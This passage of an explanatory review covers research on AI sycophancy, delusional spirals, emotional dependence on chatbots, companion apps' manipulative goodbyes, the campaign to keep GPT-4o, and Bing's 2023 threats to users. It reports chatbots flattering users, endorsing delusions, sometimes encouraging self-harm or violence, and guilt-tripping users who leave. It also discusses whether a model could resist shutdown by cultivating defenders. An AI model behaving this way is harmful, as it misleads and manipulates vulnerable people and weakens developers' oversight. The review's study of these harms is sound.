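A third set of 6,560 statements described potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed the act in 47 per cent of the replies that took a clear side.

Much of this agreement is hard to notice. The Decoder reproduces a case in which someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top Reddit reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate. According to Stanford University (2026), the models rarely wrote that a user was right and tended to agree in academic-sounding language. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. When he asked about this, a model answered that his actions, "while unconventional,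 seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

### After one conversation about a quarrel

To test how such replies affect people, Cheng and colleagues had 800 Americans recall a conflict from their own lives, such as leaving someone out of an event, and discuss it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Half of the participants talked to a version instructed to treat their behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other half to a version instructed to treat it as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable.

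Afterwards, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points, or about 10 per cent, less willing to repair the relationship by apologising, making amends or changing their behaviour.

The effects were larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute and read a single reply. In one of these, willingness to repair fell by 28 per cent. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and 75 per cent of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read the agreeable one. This may be partly because the agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

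People nonetheless rated the agreeable version's answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair, and the more objective people thought the adviser was, the more its agreement affected them. A warm, friendly style did not change how they judged the quarrel. They trusted the adviser more when they believed it was human, but its agreement influenced them just as much when they believed it was an AI.

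### What the alternative would have been

Tappin accepts these results but disputes the conclusion that sycophantic AI is harmful. He argues that an effect always depends on the alternative it is compared with. The experiment compares an AI that agrees with one that condemns, and the survey of models compares them with strangers on the internet and newspaper columnists. Someone who has fallen out with a friend would more often talk to a husband, a sister or a colleague, or brood alone, and a loyal sister may take her side more readily than any chatbot.

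The study's design supports most of his points. No group talked to a neutral AI, so the difference of 1.04 points combines any increase from agreement with any decrease from condemnation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group and explain that people often read supposedly neutral replies as approval. According to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers asked for conflicts that were ambiguous, so that participants' views could shift, and fairly minor, to spare people distress. The researchers also did not establish who had been at fault, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right, and some of the apologies that the critical version encouraged may have been unnecessary.

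A similar exchange took place in the letters pages of *Science*. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, pointed out that people flatter one another too. In their response, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues defend the comparison with outsiders, arguing that users often treat a chatbot as a neutral outside opinion. They agree that any single human baseline is imperfect and leave open how friends and relatives would compare.

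Later experiments include the missing neutral group. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral chatbot, made by having a second model strip affirming language from GPT-4o's replies. Among 1,099 people, those who had one conversation about a conflict with a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, and were not worse at taking that person's perspective, than those who talked to the neutral one.

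In a longer study with 1,364 people, some discussed personal problems 12 times over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but no more certain than users of the neutral one. Much of the effect in the *Science* experiments may therefore have come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves.

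The evidence that people prefer agreement is stronger. When 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one as the chatbot they most wanted to keep using, mainly because they felt it understood them.

Sycophancy may increase users' certainty more when the chatbot also supplies what looks like evidence, as in the number puzzle. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports such effects in three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people.

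Tappin's objection succeeds against the claim that people would be better off without chatbots, because nobody has measured what people would do instead. It is weaker when a developer is deciding how a chatbot should respond to someone who is in the wrong, because the alternative is then a different reply from the same chatbot. Cheng and colleagues tested something close to this, although a realistic alternative would be gentler than the one they used.

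### How seven reports can produce near-certainty

One conversation has modest effects, but some users have talked to a chatbot for weeks and become convinced of things that nobody around them believes. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could happen even to someone who reasons perfectly.

Their reasoner follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in response to evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

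new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose the tenant thinks it equally likely that her landlord is or isn't cheating all his tenants, so her odds are 1 to 1. The chatbot mentions a complaint about him that, she reckons, she would be twice as likely to hear if he were a cheat. That is 2-to-1 evidence, and it raises her odds to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. After seven such reports the odds are

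2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 128 to 1

which is a probability of 99.2 per cent.

Her arithmetic is correct, but she has misjudged the strength of the evidence. A report counts as 2-to-1 evidence only if she would have been half as likely to receive it from an honest landlord's file. If the chatbot finds or invents a complaint whenever she voices her suspicion, she would have received one either way. Each report is then 1-to-1 evidence, and seven of them should leave her at 50 per cent. Rational updating cannot protect her, because Bayes' rule takes as given her assumption about where the reports come from.

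### The full model

Chandra and colleagues turn this into a simulated conversation about some question with a true and a false answer. Each round has four steps.

1. The user states a view, with a probability that matches her belief. If she is 60 per cent sure of the false answer, she voices it 60 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the true answer and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing to the false one.
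3. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, the chatbot reports whatever best supports the view she has just stated, whether or not it is true. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it honestly.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that every report is honest and unselected.

The chatbot never tries to convince her of either answer. It only validates what she said last.

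Each report here is 1.5-to-1 evidence (3/5 divided by 2/5), weaker than in the tenant's case. A user who starts at 50 per cent therefore needs 12 more misleading reports than helpful ones to become 99 per cent sure of the false answer. The researchers chose 99 per cent as the point where someone might act dangerously on a belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination. They count it as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user becomes that sure of the false answer within 100 rounds.

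Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. With an impartial chatbot, spirals almost never happened. They were significantly more common at a rate of 0.1, and at a rate of 1 half of the users spiralled. The other half became just as certain of the true answer, because users tended to become certain of whichever view they happened to state early on. Average belief was still around 50 per cent, although nearly everyone had become certain. The paper cites a rough estimate that leading models have sycophancy rates of 0.5 to 0.7.

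The numbers in the model imply a tipping point. If *p* is the user's current belief in the false answer, then

chance that the next report supports it = π*p* + 0.4(1 − π)

This exceeds one half when *p* is greater than 0.4 + 0.1/π. At a sycophancy rate of 0.8, the tipping point is 52.5 per cent. A single misleading report takes the user from 50 to 60 per cent, and from then on reports are more likely to push her further into error than to pull her back. At a rate of 0.5, she needs two misleading reports. At 0.1 there is no tipping point, so only an unlucky run of reports can carry her to 99 per cent. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) builds a more elaborate model that includes the user's own biases and love of flattery. In that model, belief can settle in either of two states, one of them delusional.

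The researchers also simulated a chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of the user's beliefs. Its errors often cancelled out, so it caused fewer spirals at every rate.

### Truthful chatbots and warned users

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was a chatbot that states only true facts but chooses which to mention. Spirals became less common but still increased with the sycophancy rate. When the chatbot draws two facts, at least one supports the false answer 64 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a single fact picked at random. A truthful chatbot that always looks for the supportive fact can therefore mislead someone for a long time. Tools that make a chatbot cite real sources would not fix this problem.

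The other remedy is to warn the user. A warned user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its reports, but she has to estimate how often this one is sycophantic as she goes along. If nearly every report agrees with her, she works out that the chatbot is unreliable and stops learning from it. Her risk is much lower than an unwarned user's at every sycophancy rate, but it remains significantly higher than that of a user with an impartial chatbot when the rate is between 0.1 and 0.5. At these rates, the chatbot is honest often enough for her to keep trusting it.

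Moderate sycophancy is therefore more dangerous to a warned user than extreme sycophancy. Combining the warning with a restriction to true facts doesn't solve the problem either. A chatbot that selects true facts causes more spirals in warned users than one that makes things up, probably because selection leaves fewer signs that they can detect.

Real people probably benefit less from warnings than this ideal user does. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's flattery became sceptical, while others accepted or even welcomed it. Two men in well-known cases came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling.

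The simulations show that a spiral can happen without faulty reasoning, but not how often one does. The researchers chose the numbers, and a starting belief of 50 per cent is high for the strange ideas in the reported cases. A user who began at 1 per cent would need 23 more misleading reports than helpful ones, and would seldom voice the idea at all. The simulated user also hears only from the chatbot, so the model best fits people who have stopped discussing the matter with anyone else.

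Chandra and colleagues treat the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist. That seems too strong, because a stubborn person who ignores most of what a chatbot writes would rarely reach 99 per cent, though she wouldn't learn much from it either.

### The chat logs of 19 users

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined the chatbot conversations of 19 users. Many of the logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that a chatbot has harmed them, and journalists referred some of the other users. The researchers selected these users because harm had already occurred, and they excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. Their percentages therefore describe severe cases and don't measure how common such cases are.

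The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, most are with GPT-4o. A team that included a psychiatrist read samples and defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user endorsing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then applied the definitions to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, it matched the majority of three human raters 78 per cent of the time, and the raters sometimes disagreed with one another. Two researchers checked by hand every message Gemini marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts.

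| What the message did | How often |
|---|---|
| User showed delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot gave the user or the ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot presented itself as sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot discouraged self-harm after a user's suicidal message | 56.4% of cases |
| Chatbot encouraged or assisted self-harm after such a message | 9.9% of cases |
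| Chatbot discouraged violence after a user's violent message | 16.7% of cases |

The lower half of the table covers only 69 suicidal messages and 82 violent ones. Moore and colleagues give two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged or assisted violence, a third of cases in one passage and 17 per cent in another.

They also give two figures for sycophancy, over 70 and over 80 per cent of chatbot messages. Both may overstate the problem, because their definition includes summarising what the user has written, which good listeners also do. The more worrying behaviour was restating a user's idea and then enlarging it. One chatbot told a user that his insight was the kind that turns into intellectual property worth billions.

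Nine of the 19 users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and all of them at some point treated the chatbot as sentient. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Such messages may prolong a conversation, or people already absorbed in one may be more likely to write them. The study also had no logs from ordinary users, so it cannot show which of these patterns are specific to spirals.

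### Whether chatbots cause delusions or amplify them

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked in the same users' logs for evidence of whether chatbots contribute to delusions or merely repeat those that users would have developed anyway. They found, by a wide statistical margin, that a chatbot's earlier messages help to predict a user's next delusional message beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict.

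A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's replies, but the effect soon faded. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. Added up over time, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, because once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6 per cent of their messages, compared with 15.3 per cent for users.

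This is the most direct evidence so far that chatbots do more than echo their users. But as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge, prediction does not establish causation. For example, if a user was entering a manic episode, his illness could have made both his messages and the chatbot's more delusional over the same hours. And since all 19 users had spiralled, we cannot tell from the logs how the same replies affect people who don't.

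Clinical evidence is thinner. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes, in which Olsen and colleagues found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, and a single-patient case study by Pierre and colleagues. Neither analysed the patients' conversations. Studying people already under psychiatric care can show that a chatbot made an illness worse, but it is the wrong way to find out whether a chatbot can start one. Chandra and colleagues mention a man with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, although he may still have been vulnerable without having been diagnosed.

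Psychiatrists have long known that delusions can incorporate new technology. A 1919 paper described patients with schizophrenia who believed that a machine was controlling them, and later patients had delusions about radio and television. The technology was the subject of these delusions but not necessarily their cause. Unlike a radio, a chatbot answers its user and can agree with them. According to some cognitive models of psychosis, an overvalued idea is more likely to grow into a delusion if other people validate it instead of testing it against reality.

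The standard psychiatric manual defines delusions as beliefs that stay fixed despite conflicting evidence. By that definition, the ideal reasoner in the simulations is not deluded, since enough honest reports would change her mind. So the simulations may explain how someone becomes convinced, but not why he stays convinced when his family objects.

On present evidence, chatbots probably amplify delusions in some vulnerable people, but we don't know whether they can cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Amplification alone can be serious if it turns a passing suspicion into a belief that a person acts on.

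The direct test would be to randomly assign people to a chatbot that encourages delusions, but Mehta and colleagues rule this out as unethical. A change of model might serve as a substitute. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudoscientific ideas in 20-turn conversations on ChatGPT's public website. After weighting by severity, they found three times as much bad behaviour per turn in GPT-4o as in GPT-5, including flattery, escalation and support for delusions. GPT-5 still flattered users and rarely contradicted them.

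If chatbots contribute to delusions, new cases should have become rarer among people who moved from one model to the other. To check this, researchers would need to know which version each patient used and how it behaved at the time. Kirgis and colleagues retested one model through the API two months later and found that its behaviour had reversed, although its name was the same.

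## Emotional dependence on chatbots and companions

People can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot through ordinary use, even when they know they are talking to a program. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many of the users who objected had no delusions. Some missed a tool they used at work, and others wrote that they had lost a friend.

Suppose the tenant's dispute drags on into the winter. She could ring her sister, but her sister has small children and goes to bed at ten. The chatbot answers at two in the morning, and its replies are as kind the fortieth time as the first. If it has a memory, she doesn't have to explain the background again. So she tries the chatbot first, and each conversation makes the next one easier, because the chatbot has the latest details and her sister hasn't heard them. By spring she gives its advice about her plans more weight than she did in the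 autumn, because it has comforted her and often been right, and because she hears fewer opinions from anyone else.

In this story, warmth, constant availability and memory all bring her back. Researchers have tested warmth and memory separately, and warmth seems to matter much more.

### A trial that varied a chatbot's warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a chatbot's internal state to change how strongly it seeks a relationship with its user without affecting its other abilities. Written instructions to be warm or distant would have been unreliable, since a user can undo them by asking for a different style.

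A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer before choosing the next word. Kirk and colleagues collected thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one detached. From these they learned a single list of numbers, *v*, called a steering vector. Adding it at one layer makes the relationship-seeking reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the detached reply more likely. If *a* is the model's ordinary state at that layer, then

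steered state = *a* + λ*v*

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the model, a version of Meta's Llama, joked, professed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and confided in the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. In a preliminary test, 297 people's ratings of how relationship-seeking the model was rose steadily with λ, while its replies stayed coherent.

The model's score on a standard sycophancy test also rose, from 37 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 89 per cent at λ = 1.5. The main trial used a somewhat narrower range of λ. Because sycophancy rose with warmth, the trial measures their combined effect.

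About 2,000 British adults then each talked to one of five versions, from λ = −1 to λ = 1, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional matters, and the rest debated government policy. Half had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a survey a month later.

Users liked the moderate dose, λ = 0.5, best, and it also produced the most attachment. Both liking and attachment were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because people are put off when a machine claims to have life experiences. A developer who adjusted warmth to make users happiest would therefore end up near the setting that makes them most attached. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model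 corresponded to λ = 0.28, slightly closer to 0.5 than to zero.

People's preference for the warm versions shrank over the month. After the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because users had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed throughout. Training on people's reactions to single conversations therefore relies on reactions from when warmth is most appealing.

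Attachment moved in the opposite direction. Each week participants rated their separation distress, meaning how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. It was 6 points higher with warm versions than with cold ones. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones, even though people felt less understood over time. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect the approaching end as much as a gradual build-up.

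About 45 per cent of participants came to like the chatbot more and to miss it more, as people do with a new friend or hobby. But 23 per cent missed it more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from research on addiction. The researchers estimate that one additional person develops this second pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm version also discusses emotional matters. These are signs of dependence in a general population after ten minutes of use a day, but nobody was diagnosed with an addiction.

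Participants easily noticed when a chatbot had memory, but it had almost no effect on their enjoyment or attachment. They also found warm versions without memory more personalised than cold ones, so warmth may create much of the impression of being known. However, a month of short conversations is a weak test of how a chatbot's memory might affect people over years.

In the trial, Kirk and colleagues also measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to take problems to the chatbot between sessions and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice. Compared with political conversations, emotional ones raised reliance by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since a conversation about one's marriage contains more to act on than a debate about taxes. But the gap also grew, which suggests that the same kind of text had more influence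 on what people did as the month went on.

### What companion apps write when users leave

A chatbot can also discourage a user from leaving when she says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 replies to farewell messages, 200 from each of six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges. The researchers then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and sorted the replies by hand.

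In five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies were manipulative by the researchers' criteria. The rates were 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is marketed as a wellness aid and belongs to a public benefit corporation, had none. With Flourish included, the overall rate was 31 per cent.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a farewell. Each person received either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

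| Tactic | Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A polite goodbye | – | 16 seconds |
| Hint of something to miss | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | Complains of not getting an answer | 20% | 55 seconds |
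| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds |

The apps also sometimes ignored the farewell, a tactic the researchers did not test. The researchers report in their abstract that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times. That figure refers to the number of messages people sent, compared with people who received a polite goodbye and sent almost none. Even the most effective reply kept users in the conversation for only about a minute and a half.

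Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained many of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they were leaving and more than two fifths answered politely. In another experiment, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. These replies seem to exploit manners and curiosity, and they work without an existing attachment, so the experiments are better evidence of manipulation than of emotional dependence.

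In a final experiment, people said how they would judge a company whose chatbot wrote such messages. Restraint and claims of neglect made them much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The hint kept users longest but did not have this effect, so customer complaints would give a company little reason to remove it.

The audit does not establish what caused the replies. De Freitas and colleagues suspect they are deliberate, pointing out that most of these apps make money from longer use. A model could also write such replies without anyone asking it to, if it learned from romantic fiction or from users who enjoyed drama. Meta's training on heart reactions had a side effect in the opposite direction, making the model say goodbye too early.

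### Whether companions relieve loneliness

People turn to AI companions partly because they help, at least for a while. De Freitas and other colleagues had earlier found that talking to a companion eases loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. That research included a week of daily 15-minute conversations. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites interviews with 18 Replika users, who found the relationship rewarding and valued a listener who accepted them without judgment.

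The benefit is harder to find over a longer period. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm versions lifted people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than cold ones, but the difference shrank over the month. After four weeks, warmth had made no detectable difference to loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing. People who discussed emotional matters ended in slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the debaters had apparently improved, while those who talked about their feelings had stayed the same. The researchers therefore suggest that the emotional conversations were a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm.

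Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, found a similar null result in a four-week trial of 981 people run by MIT and OpenAI. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. None of these conditions significantly changed loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it did not test whether people would have been better off without one.

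Fang and colleagues also found that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, including greater loneliness, whatever their assigned condition. Press accounts and later papers often cite this correlation as though it came from the randomised comparison. Someone whose partner has just moved out will probably talk to a chatbot more that month and end the month lonelier, whether the chatbot helped her or made things worse. Heavy use is a reasonable warning sign, but the trial doesn't establish that it causes loneliness.

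It is similarly unclear whether companions crowd out other people. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 183 people. Guingrich and Graziano attributed the effects on participants' social lives partly to how humanlike they thought the chatbot was. This fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that warm versions moved users 14 points on a 100-point scale from seeing the AI as a tool towards seeing it as a friend. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, researchers encouraged 89 people to use commercial chatbots for emotional support for five weeks, while 60 others carried on as usual. The encouraged users grew more attached to the chatbots but largely kept up their human relationships.

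More recent work raises doubts about how to measure dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter (74) agreed that they were dependent, yet they did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires, which borrow heavily from research on addiction. They used chatbots more often than the others, and more of them said that a chatbot's support for their thoughts and feelings influenced their use. But the typical member of this group disagreed that she used chatbots to manage her feelings. Their dependence mostly consisted of handing over tasks and losing confidence in doing them alone.

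Emotional use is nonetheless common. In the survey that preceded Kirk and colleagues' trial, a third of British adults had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. Most had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. A month of such emotional use seems to do the average user little lasting good or harm, but rare, severe cases may not show up in an average, and some have led to deaths and lawsuits.

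### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI's presenters had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Within hours, users were posting petitions and protests, many under the hashtag #Keep4o.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the following week. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or similar tasks. One user wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others objected mainly to having no choice. Users' rights came up about three times as often in posts that described the change as forced or imposed as in the rest, though only 31 posts described it that way. The posts came from 381 accounts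 and reflect the campaigners' feelings, so they don't show how many users agreed.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and that removing the models suddenly had been a mistake. In September, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching some emotional conversations to another model even when they had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI confirmed this and described it as a safety measure.

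OpenAI announced the final retirement of GPT-4o on 29 January 2026. It explained that newer models now offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). Campaigners replied that free users could not choose it and that ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5. Even 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users is probably hundreds of thousands of people. During a live podcast that February, a host told Altman that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. According to Fortune, Altman said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept".

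This time OpenAI did not change its mind, and it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could still use it inside customised chatbots until 3 April. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around this retirement. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 per cent its style and the quality of its replies, 29 per cent users' rights and 28 per cent the lack of an equal replacement. Only about 2 per cent of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives.

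The campaign has continued with smaller demands. In late February, some thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's offices and brought hundreds of paper cranes, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an October report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. By October, 23,930 people had signed the main petition. Campaigners who had asked for the model back now asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, or at least to promise not to delete them. Anthropic made a similar promise for its own models in 2025. Programmers can still use some versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end in January 2027.

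### Influence on a developer without intent

Some commentators have described these events as a model resisting its shutdown by winning people over. This could mean that GPT-4o deliberately cultivated defenders across millions of separate conversations in order to survive. It could also mean that training made the model appealing, so people defended it when OpenAI took it away.

The simpler explanation accounts for everything in the public record. Lai and Wu studied users' posts, not the model's replies, so they cannot rule out that GPT-4o sometimes encouraged the protest. But even if it did, that would not show that it had a plan, because a model trained to agree would probably support a user who already wanted to campaign. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to form relationships and was then surprised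 when the training worked.

The model's text was one cause of OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o, but not the only one. OpenAI says it did so because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". The preference for its style is an effect of the text itself, but people would have needed time to move away from any tool they had built their work around. Users have also organised protests over changes to social networks, which involved no chatbot. A company would worry about losing paying customers in either case.

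Users defending a model doesn't prove that it manipulated them, either. Some autistic users, for instance, had relied on GPT-4o to sort out their feelings and put them into words, and they may have been right that its replacement suited them less well. Others described the newer models as cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT models, disputes that the newer ones were less empathetic. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its removal, which would be a safety problem whether or not the model intends it.

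OpenAI kept control throughout, and the protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. GPT-4o's influence may last longer, because OpenAI developed later models with the same feedback in mind. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI developer said that GPT-4o's character came from random factors in training and that the company could not reproduce it. If so, chance produced a personality, users became attached to it, and OpenAI then built some of its warmth into later models. This process resembles training on ratings, except that it selected among whole models through a company's product decisions, rather than among individual replies.

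In the AI-box games, the outcome depended on persuading the gatekeeper. At OpenAI, the pressure that led to the reversal in August came from customers, and some staff in the gatekeeper's position remained unpersuaded. Wu quotes a member of the technical staff, known online as roon, who called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. Teaching staff to resist a chatbot's arguments would therefore not have prevented the reversal.

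## Recorded cases, from Bing's threats in 2023 to the lawsuits of 2026

Experiments measure a chatbot's effect on the average participant and seldom follow anyone after the conversation ends. News reports and court files sometimes do. The cases in them are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how common such events are, but some link a particular text to what a particular reader did after reading it. The useful questions about each case are what the system wrote, what the reader came to believe or feel, what the reader then did, and how good the evidence is for each step.

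### Bing's threats

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of testers a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot, whose internal name was Sydney. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model and could search the web, but it could not send a message to anyone or act on an account.

Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, published the confidential instructions of Bing's chatbot on Twitter. When he later asked the chatbot what it thought of him, it called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality" and wrote, "My rules are more important than not harming you." The AI Incident Database's *Bing AI Search Tool Reportedly Declared Threats against Users* reproduces his post and one by the philosopher Seth Lazar, who recorded the chatbot threatening him and then deleting the message.

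Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, had the best-known exchange. The chatbot told him that it loved him and that he did not really love his wife. When he tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice, then went back to talking about love. According to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023), Roose was too disturbed to sleep that night. The chatbot also compared Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press to Hitler. O'Brien knew that it could not think or feel, but its insults still unsettled him.

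Transcripts and screenshots show what the chatbot wrote, and the readers described how they felt. None of them is known to have done anything it urged. The chatbot could not have carried out its threats to von Hagen, because it could reach him only through the text on his screen. Those threats, like the invented one to tell the tenant's employer, could have worked only by frightening the person who read them. Von Hagen and the reporters published what they had read, and Microsoft changed the product within days.

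Microsoft at first limited testers to five questions per conversation and fifty a day, and the chatbot began to decline questions about its feelings. The cap on conversation length resembled the 2012 advice against long conversations with an oracle, but Microsoft had a different reason. Jordi Ribas, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model", which then answers less accurately or in an unintended tone. He did not discuss how a long conversation might affect the user.

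Another Microsoft vice president, Yusuf Mehdi, told NPR that the company had not expected testers to hold personal conversations that lasted hours. He said there had been a handful of bad exchanges among a million testers, and that Microsoft did not regret the release because only customers could have uncovered such scenarios. Arvind Narayanan, who later argued with a co-author that AI is a normal technology, thought the release was irresponsible because the product would interact with so many people.

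At least one customer had apparently found the problem already. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022. When he warned an earlier version of Sydney that he might report it, it allegedly replied that no one would listen to him or believe him, and told him, "You are alone and powerless." Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though Microsoft acknowledged testing Sydney in India. Such a message would be much worse for someone who already felt alone and powerless than for a reporter, who can turn it into a front-page story.

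*What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with global catastrophes, argued that Bing was a poor example of the AI systems that might seek power. Bing did things its designers did not want, but its behaviour looked like the result of unfinished training and gave little sign that it was planning towards a goal. The essay also argued that the release did not show that companies would be equally careless with a system that could kill people, since they have more reason for caution as the danger grows. Its main lesson was that competition can push companies to release systems before they are ready.

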